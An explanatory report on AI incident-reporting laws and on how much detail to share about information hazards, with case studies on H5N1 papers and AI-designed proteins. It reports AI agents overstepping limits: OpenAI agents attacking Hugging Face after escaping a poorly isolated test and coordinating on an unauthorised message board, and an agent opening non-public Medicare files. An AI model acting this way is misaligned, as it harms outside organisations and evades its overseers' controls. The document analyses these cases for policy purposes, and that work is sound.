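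CIRCIA requires the victim of an attack to report it. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital, the hospital will have to report the attack, but the chatbot's developer won't have to report the criminal. A large AI company would probably have to report a break-in at its own offices, since information technology is one of the 16 sectors the law covers. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 and describes its terms, but nobody outside the government can be sure of them until the rule is published. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

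### Harm and near misses

A harm trigger requires a report after harm such as a death or a large financial loss. A near-miss trigger also covers events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. For example, a near-miss trigger would require a report if spies stole a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone. Under the first of the state laws' four definitions, the theft must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury.

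Only the fourth definition, about models that deceive their developers, triggers reports of near misses. It concerns the behaviour of models, so it does not cover near misses in which a person misuses one.

The bill New York's legislature first passed, S. 6953-B, had a much broader reporting rule. It covered the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments published by the New York State Senate replaced that text with California's definition, so New York's short deadline no longer applies to most of these events.

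A harm trigger is easier to apply because companies and officials can usually agree on whether someone has died, while they may disagree for months about whether a jailbreak demonstrated an increased risk. But serious harm is rare, and an authority that receives reports only after it occurs learns about a weakness too late to prevent the first case.

Aviation in the United States uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Operators must notify investigators immediately of an accident, while pilots can report less serious safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, the space agency. NASA doesn't regulate pilots, which makes it easier for them to admit mistakes. The aviation regulator also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports within ten days.

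Under the EU's code, a near miss can be a reason for a developer to update the risk report it gives the AI Office, even though the developer doesn't have to report it as a serious incident. Officials may then learn about the near miss, though more slowly than through an incident report and as part of a longer document.

### A user with weapons instructions

If a user gets accurate instructions for making a chemical weapon and the developer bans the account before anyone is hurt, the three state laws require no report because no catastrophic risk has materialised. The EU's duty doesn't apply either, since the conversation has led to no death, injury or other serious harm. CIRCIA doesn't apply because nobody has attacked a computer system. As far as their cases are known, none of these laws required a report on the ChatGPT users in the July 2026 investigation either. The rules on referrals,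 discussed separately, cover whether to tell the police about such a user.

If the user instead made the weapon and killed three people, the EU's duty would apply once the developer learned of its model's role, and a signatory to the code would have ten days to report. The state laws would probably still not apply, because the attack would have far fewer than 50 victims. A developer could therefore have to report an attack in France to the EU without having to report a similar attack in California to the state.

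### The attack on Hugging Face

The next two incidents show how quickly a developer may disclose a serious event, although neither involved a person misusing a model. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's investigators concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI told the public the next day and published the detailed report on 26 August.

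California's law was already in force when a model carried out the cyberattack, but no public account suggests that the attack injured anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage. The only definition that might still apply is the one about deception. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the attack happened "during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation".

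The exception for tests might not apply, because a test designed to make models hack isn't necessarily designed to make them deceive their developer. METR, which reviewed the incident, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. Regulators could argue that this subverted the company's controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents had broken out of a badly isolated test without deceiving anyone, and the wording of the law partly supports that reply.

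If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to California, counting from 20 July. A public announcement would not have replaced the formal report. No public account appears to show whether OpenAI filed one. Such reports are exempt from public-records law, so outsiders can't use that law to get a copy from the state. California's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027, but it will contain only anonymous totals.

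It is also unclear whether the EU's reporting duty applied, because it covers providers of models on the EU market and the attack began with a model that OpenAI had not released. If CIRCIA had been in force, Hugging Face might have had to report as the victim within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred. But a report on 16 July could hardly have identified the attacker, because OpenAI only did so four days later. CISA would have needed information from both companies to understand the attack.

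### The Medicare portal

The second incident took much longer to come out. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' actions | 11 to 13 July | June |
| OpenAI learns of their role | 20 July | August |
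| OpenAI's disclosure | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to the government |
| Time from event to disclosure | 8 days from the end of the attack | 72 to 101 days |
| Time from learning to disclosure | 1 day | 10 to 40 days |

The date ranges for the Medicare portal case allow for any day in June and any day in August. The attack on Hugging Face was easier to disclose quickly because Hugging Face had already announced it. There was no such announcement in the Medicare case, so the Australian government depended more on OpenAI to notice the incident and report it.

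None of the American state laws would have required a report, because opening files doesn't injure anyone and there's no sign of a $1 billion loss. The EU's law wouldn't have applied to harm in Australia. If the portal had belonged to an EU country and the files had contained personal data, the incident might have counted as a serious breach of rights that EU law protects.

A deadline could have shortened only part of the delay. With a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to tell the government about the incident by 3 September. With a 15-day limit, it could have waited until 10 September if it had learned of the incident on 26 August or later. Neither limit would have affected the time between June and August, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. A law could reduce that delay only by requiring developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice such incidents.

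### The dispute over scope

Developers fear that a broad trigger would overwhelm authorities with reports of minor events, as the Frontier Model Forum has argued. CIRCIA illustrates the possible scale. One security executive told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. If one in twenty had a reportable incident each year, CISA would have to handle 15,800 reports, or about 43 a day, with a reduced staff. Many organisations asked CISA to narrow the rule, and the agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025.

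Reporting can also distract people who are trying to stop an attack. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security firm CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that the last thing an organisation needs during an attack is to "send several forms to different entities". CIRCIA would reduce this burden by accepting some reports that organisations have already made to other federal agencies.

The comparison with CIRCIA helps the developers' case less than it may seem, though, because very few companies train frontier models. If 20 developers each reported ten near misses a year, an authority would receive 200 reports, or less than one per working day. The number would become unmanageable only if the law counted every flagged conversation as a near miss, since most flags are false.

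Critics of narrow triggers worry that companies will decide what the government learns. The Hugging Face incident is a good example. OpenAI published a long account, but Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He sent the company 16 questions and demanded documents by 1 October. OpenAI told Scripps News that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Both may be true, since a detailed report can still omit what an investigator most wants to know. But without a clear duty to report, Hawley had to open an investigation to ask for the rest.

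The state laws give officials some other sources of information. Members of the public can report incidents in all three states. California and Illinois protect employees who deal with these risks if they reveal a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries cover only the company's internal use of its models, not customers' use.

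A short list of reportable near misses would answer most objections on both sides. It could include the theft of a model's weights, an agent's break-in at another organisation, and a safeguard failure that gave users detailed help with a weapon. The duty to report would apply only after a reviewer confirmed the event, and the report would describe the failure without naming users. These rules would have covered both of OpenAI's incidents while leaving out ordinary false alarms. The company would still have to judge whether the help was detailed enough to count.

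Developers would also need some assurance about how officials could use these reports. The state laws exempt reports from public-records requests, but they don't prevent an attorney general from using one against the company that filed it. CIRCIA limits the use of a report as evidence in enforcement actions, though officials can still pursue the incident with other evidence. CIRCIA's rule is better for near misses, because a company that admits a mistake early shouldn't be worse off than one that hides it.

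### OpenAI's call for national rules

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules on AI safety, including incident reporting, testing standards and independent assessments. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the regulation should be "capability-based". OpenAI's request makes it harder for other developers to claim that any reporting duty would be unworkable. But the published summary of the proposal doesn't specify which events should trigger a report, and a national rule with a narrow trigger could require less than OpenAI already discloses voluntarily. The company also has a commercial interest in following one set of national rules instead of different rules in each state.

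Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would give them 15 days to report to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a company to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have required a report about that attack. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test of an unreleased model. The testing exception presumably exists so that developers don't have to report every alarming test result, but an attack that reaches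 another company's computers is more than a test result. Lieu and Moran could limit the exception to tests whose effects stay inside the developer's own systems.

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revision has yet to appear. A presidential order from December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the state duties could be at risk even if Congress does nothing.

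Industry groups want a single standard. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who plans to reintroduce his own reporting bill, replied that states can test different approaches (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers's argument is weaker for incident reporting than for other AI rules, because the state laws fine only large developers and already share a definition.

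The existing state laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, although New York would still require copies of the reports. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits, which Illinois was the first state to demand, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A federal law that covered only incident reports would therefore leave developers with a separate duty in Illinois, unless Congress overrode the state's law.

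Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before it adjourns. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says there is support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

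## How much detail to share

When a developer reports a critical safety incident, California asks for a short, plain description of what happened. Officials can learn from this that a filter failed, but another company may need the exact requests that got past it to check whether its own filter has the same weakness, and those requests would also help an attacker. Developers can usually share more about a weakness that somebody can fix quickly, and should share less otherwise. Most recipients need only part of the information, so developers rarely have to choose between publishing everything and telling nobody. But restricted sharing works only if somebody has agreed to run it, and nobody had agreed to do that in a 2012 dispute over bird flu research.

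### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea without any details, because learning that something is possible may persuade a capable person to try it. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to public information can also increase the risk, because attackers have many possible methods to consider and experts who discuss the ones they fear most help narrow the search.

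A report about AI misuse can help an attacker in three main ways.

| What the report gives away | Example | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A method | The steps a model gave a user for making a poison | It saves work and mistakes |
| A promising idea | The news that a model can redesign a known toxin | It suggests where to look |
| A failing safeguard | The wording that gets a request past a filter | It shows which route is open |

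Bostrom points out that the better defenders become at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy, though he has no separate category for failing safeguards.

A report can reveal a dangerous idea even if it leaves out the method. Urbina and colleagues used a drug-design model to search for toxic molecules. They did not publish a list of what it found, but readers still learned that such a search was possible.

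### The argument for withholding

The argument for keeping a detail secret has four premises:

1. The detail would help some people do serious harm, and they could not easily get it elsewhere.
2. Some of those people would obtain it, from a publication or a leak.
3. Defenders would gain less from the detail than attackers would, or could manage without it.
4. Nobody can take information back once it has spread, whereas a secret can always come out later.

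Companies often argue that attackers could get the detail elsewhere, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did when biosecurity experts criticised their chatbots' answers. Bostrom's point about attention weakens that argument, because attackers may overlook a fact among millions of others until a developer announces that the fact alarmed its biologists.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking a document, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients, 40% with 50 and 95% with 300. A warning for every hospital in a country should therefore contain only information that its writer would accept becoming public.

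The person holding a detail may not know enough to judge who would gain more from it. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed mice normally resistant to the disease. The technique might have worked on smallpox, but neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to secret government information on smallpox proliferation that would have helped them assess the danger. AI developers have the same problem when they decide alone what is safe to publish. They can reduce it by showing the material to a government specialist first.

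Publishing information is irreversible, but withholding it can also do permanent harm if an attacker uses a weakness that defenders never heard about. Secrecy can backfire too because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

### The argument for sharing

Whoever finds a weakness often can't fix it. If an AI developer discovers that its model can help customers disguise an order for dangerous DNA, the developer can't change DNA suppliers' screening software. The suppliers can, but only if they know what to look for. Attackers may discover the same trick on their own, and secrecy then keeps it only from the suppliers.

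Sharing also lets other people find mistakes. A developer may believe a model's answer is dangerous when an experienced virologist would see at once that it could never work. If nobody outside the company sees the answer, officials may spend months preparing for the wrong threat.

In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists could poison the milk supply. The researchers wanted to show how to protect the supply. The journal published the study anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer. Its case was fairly strong because dairy companies could use the study to improve their precautions. A private briefing would probably have let them do that too, although a published study is harder for a reluctant company to ignore.

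Most disagreements over sharing a particular detail are about whether defenders need it to act, and whether they would act on it before attackers did. Depending on the answers, it can make sense to share a warning widely but keep the evidence behind it within a small group.

### Whether anyone can fix the weakness

Software makers can often fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of computers. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure can therefore end in publication, because the details lose most of their danger as users install the update. By contrast, a vaccine may take months or years to develop and longer to reach everyone, so a published method for making a virus more dangerous could remain useful to attackers for decades.

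Some details about software, like some about biology, are too dangerous to publish. Flaws in old equipment are an example. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a pump controller whose manufacturer closed ten years ago. No patch will arrive, and a water company may keep using the controller for another 15 years. Publishing a working attack would endanger the company throughout that time, so the researcher should leave out the attack and tell operators how to disconnect or shield the controller. If nobody knows who owns the controllers, a public warning that names the product may be the only way to reach the owners, even though attackers will read it too.

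Gaps in DNA screening are a counterexample from biology, because the companies that make the screening software can correct them. A better rule is to decide how much detail to share based on who can close the gap and how long that will take.

| Weakness | Who can fix it | How long the details stay dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a current web browser | Its maker | Until users install the update |
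| A flaw in unsupported equipment | Nobody, though operators can disconnect it | Until operators replace the equipment |
| A jailbreak of a closed AI model | The developer | Until the developer blocks it and its variations |
| A jailbreak of a downloaded AI model | Nobody, for copies already in use | As long as people find the model useful |
| A gap in DNA-screening software | The software's makers | Until suppliers install the fix |
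| A way to make a virus more dangerous | Nobody, though vaccines and drugs may limit the harm | Years, perhaps indefinitely |

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers compare the old software with the new to see what changed. Withholding the details after a patch comes out therefore gives less protection than it once did to users who are slow to install it, especially now that AI models can do much of the comparing.

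### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

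The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them. The board, which the government set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001, could only give advice. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the details that would let someone make the viruses. The journals agreed, as Holtcamp reports, but *Science* first wanted a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

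In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused their work on such viruses, initially for 60 days but eventually for a year. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of both papers.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority now thought the papers would not enable an attack in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations might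 help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature, and it feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States held back useful health information.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would help someone misuse the research immediately. They also doubted that surveillance systems were good enough to make much use of the mutations. All 18 voting members had the same papers and the same classified briefing, so the disagreement was hardly due to missing information. In *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research*, a November 2012 report, NSABB acknowledged that such assessments ultimately depend on informed but subjective judgements.

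Restricted sharing had also proved impractical. In March, the board asked about a secure way to give the details only to people who needed them, and officials said they had not found one. American and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information were among the obstacles, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

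It is hard to tell how much this influenced the vote. Berns considered it part of the explanation, while the board emphasised the new scientific evidence in its official findings. But without a way to share the details selectively, redaction would have kept them from flu researchers as well as terrorists, which made full publication look better than it otherwise would have.

The National Institutes of Health accepted the recommendations in April, and both papers appeared by the end of June. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions, as CIDRAP News reported in *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*.

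The board's November report did offer a test for future flu research. It listed four features that may justify restricting or delaying publication:

1. The work creates a virus that spreads more easily or causes worse disease, with a risk of substantial harm.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures are missing or weak.
4. Someone could misuse the results with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

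The board thought that a study might deserve restrictions without having all four. It left the design of an access system to others.

The US government then put more effort into deciding which experiments to fund. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a 2013 framework under which the health department would fund certain H5N1 experiments only if it expected the researchers to share the results broadly. This avoids a dispute over whether to publish a finished paper. AI developers can't do the same because they don't commission the misuse they discover, so they always have to decide how much to share after the information exists.

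### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A study of AI-designed proteins succeeded where the H5N1 plan had failed. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite a dangerous protein so that its genetic code no longer resembled what DNA suppliers' screening software checks for, while its predicted shape stayed much the same. The software might then approve an order it should have flagged.

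The researchers treated this like an unknown software flaw. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that they worked in confidence for ten months with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and officials to develop fixes, and waited to publish until the fixes were widely in use. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) described the work in *Science* on 2 October, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

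Heise's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised* reports that researchers created more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening systems. Thousands got through. After the systems were fixed, they caught 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work, but the 3% they missed is not trivial.

These figures are computer predictions, because the team did not make the dangerous proteins. A later laboratory study using harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the improved software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether an attacker could succeed by ordering a redesigned gene in short pieces. Two of the four improved systems reliably recognised pieces as short as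 50 letters of genetic code without further changes, and the other two did better after being updated. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

Deciding what to publish was difficult. Some of the officials and experts whom the team consulted wanted full openness so that others could build on the work, and others wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, as The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports. The team then arranged for IBBIS, the Geneva biosecurity non-profit, to control access to the sensitive material:

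1. IBBIS sorts the data and computer code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to software that could do real damage.
2. A scientist who wants access states their identity, employer and intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
4. An approved scientist signs an agreement, which includes a duty of secrecy, and receives the material.

The arrangement also allows for releasing material once it becomes less dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement permanently. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally accepted tiered access to manage an information hazard.

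This was easier than the H5N1 case because suppliers could install a fix, an organisation was willing to act as gatekeeper, and somebody paid for it. The researchers also controlled the material from the beginning, whereas the H5N1 board received finished papers. But the gatekeeper is not fully independent. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS co-wrote the study, as did employees of companies that sell DNA or screening software. Their knowledge was essential to the fix, but a committee with no stake in the study would be better placed to judge a critic's request for the data.

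The 2026 study shows how researchers can publish results about failing safeguards. It reports how well each of the four systems performed but identifies their makers only as Provider 1 to Provider 4, so readers can't tell which one to avoid or target. The file listing which sequences each system missed is available only through IBBIS.

### Labels, tiers and delays

Cyber defenders often mark a warning with a Traffic Light Protocol label, which shows how widely recipients may share the warning.

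| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels are quick to apply, and security teams around the world understand them. But they have no legal force of their own, and a recipient who ignores one usually risks only being left out of the next warning. That may be enough for a malicious web address that will be useless in a week, but a label alone is too weak for a biological method that stays dangerous for decades.

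Criminal penalties enforce classification, but most of the people who maintain AI models' filters can't see classified information. A government also can't normally classify what a private company discovers on its own, and, as one microbiologist told Holtcamp about the H5N1 dispute, the United States can't classify foreign research. Classification therefore suits a government's own intelligence better than a developer's findings.

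Organizations can sort information into tiers by content before sending it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) proposes three tiers for reporting tests of what AI models can do in biology.

| Tier | Who receives it | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main results and limitations |
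| 2 | Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and interpretation |
| 3 | Only those who need it to act, such as the model's developer or a security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

The results can change the tier. A public report would normally name the models, but the Forum advises against drawing attention to a model that gives harmful answers and has poor safeguards. It also recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk. The two recommendations conflict when a poorly protected model is already publicly available. Naming it seems right if customers or experts can do something about the problem, but the evaluator should tell the developer first.

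A jailbreak that exposes dangerous biology belongs in the most restricted tier. Ten days after publishing the tiers, the Forum announced the agreement under which its members exchange jailbreaks. The two policies are compatible if a company receives a jailbreak only when its own model may share the weakness, but then someone has to check whether each rival's model may be vulnerable before sending anything.

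The Forum also proposes releasing details of a vulnerability more widely after the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A deadline makes little sense for a weakness nobody can fix, because the information will be just as dangerous when the deadline arrives. In such cases, having experts review the decision on a set date would be safer than releasing the details automatically.

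### Sharing a filter instead of the knowledge behind it

Governments can sometimes help a developer recognise dangerous requests without teaching it why they are dangerous. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. US law makes much of the knowledge about their design secret, regardless of who produces it, so a developer can't simply hire physicists to write down what its model must never output.

Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists tested Claude and gave the company a list of warning signs that they were allowed to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as those about power stations or medicine. In August 2025 it reported about 96% accuracy in early tests.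 That figure is the company's own, and it is weak evidence of how well the classifier works on real traffic, where dangerous requests are extremely rare.

SecureDNA, a DNA screening project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, encrypts both the customer's order and its database of dangerous sequences, and compares them while encrypted. The supplier learns whether there is a match, but nobody can read the database as a list of things to make, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

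Even when a developer keeps a filter's rules secret, each blocked request reveals something about them. Someone who could send unlimited requests might gradually work out what the developer is worried about, so developers need to watch for people who test the filter's boundaries. Secrecy also makes the filter's mistakes harder to correct. A scientist whose harmless question is blocked can't see the rule that blocked it, and the developer's own staff may not fully understand the rule either.

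The approach would be harder to apply to biology, because thousands of vaccine researchers ask questions that resemble an attacker's, while few civilians need to know how to design a nuclear weapon. A government could still give developers test questions and the correct decision for each, without revealing which programme or pathogen prompted it.

### One signal at four levels of detail

An invented case shows how a developer might divide up what it knows. A man tells a chatbot that he is writing a training course for a vaccine company. Over several weeks he asks about altering a virus, and then about ordering DNA through a firm that has no laboratory. The developer's filter checks each conversation separately and misses the pattern, but a reviewer eventually notices it.

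| Level | What the developer writes | Recipients | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | "A user got past our biology filter. We banned the account, corrected the filter and told the authorities." | Everyone | Count such failures and ask the developer about them |
| Industry warning | "The user claimed to be writing a vaccine training course and spread his questions over many conversations. He also asked about buying DNA through a firm with no laboratory." | AI developers and DNA suppliers | Look for the same cover story, and ask such firms where the DNA will go |
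| Technical report | The warning, plus the type of research involved and the exact requests that the filter missed, without the model's answers | Biosecurity staff at other developers, and government testers | Try the requests on other models and repair the filters that fail |
| Full file | Every conversation, including the answers, with the man's name and payment details | A specialist FBI unit | Judge how much help he received, check for refused DNA orders and decide whether to visit him |

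The public notice tells an attacker almost nothing useful but is also not much help to a defender. The industry warning does far more good with a small increase in risk. It reveals a cover story, which the man's associates could drop if they saw the warning, so the developer might wait a few days before sending it if the FBI was about to act.

The technical report reveals a failing safeguard, so only people who can fix such failures should get it. They don't need the model's answers, because a company can test the same requests securely on its own model and compare the results with its own rules.

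The FBI doesn't need to give the full file on a reported user to everyone working on the case. An agent who will visit the user needs a name and a plain summary of the concern. A government virologist needs the scientific conversation but not the name. Splitting the file this way protects the user's privacy if the user turns out to be harmless, and keeps a possible method away from people who have no use for it. One investigator should still be able to see everything, because an innocent explanation may be clear only from the whole exchange.

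### Claims that outsiders can't check

Secrecy makes it hard to tell a real danger from a mistaken or self-serving claim. A developer might exaggerate what its model can do to impress investors or encourage rules that burden smaller rivals. It might also cite security to hide an embarrassing failure. Readers of a one-line public notice can't distinguish either from an honest warning. Critics of Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign made a similar complaint.

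The most serious claims are the hardest for the public to check. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines, a developer that says its model lacks a dangerous ability may need to publish more evidence, partly so that others can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general findings, such as the overall level of risk. This is reasonable, because evidence of a dangerous ability may itself be dangerous. But the public then has to take the most alarming statements largely on trust, including those that governments might use to justify restricting a model.

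Independent reviewers could reduce the need for trust by reading the full evidence under a duty of secrecy and publishing their conclusion, along with any disagreement among them. The H5N1 board did roughly this, and the public could see from its 12 to 6 vote that well-informed experts were divided. A developer shouldn't choose all its own reviewers, because they may depend on it for future work or access.

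When a company announces a finding but keeps the evidence secret, it could also publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. A reviewer who opened the file years later could use the code to confirm that it was the original. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the evidence was sound to begin with, but the company couldn't change the evidence afterwards without being detected.
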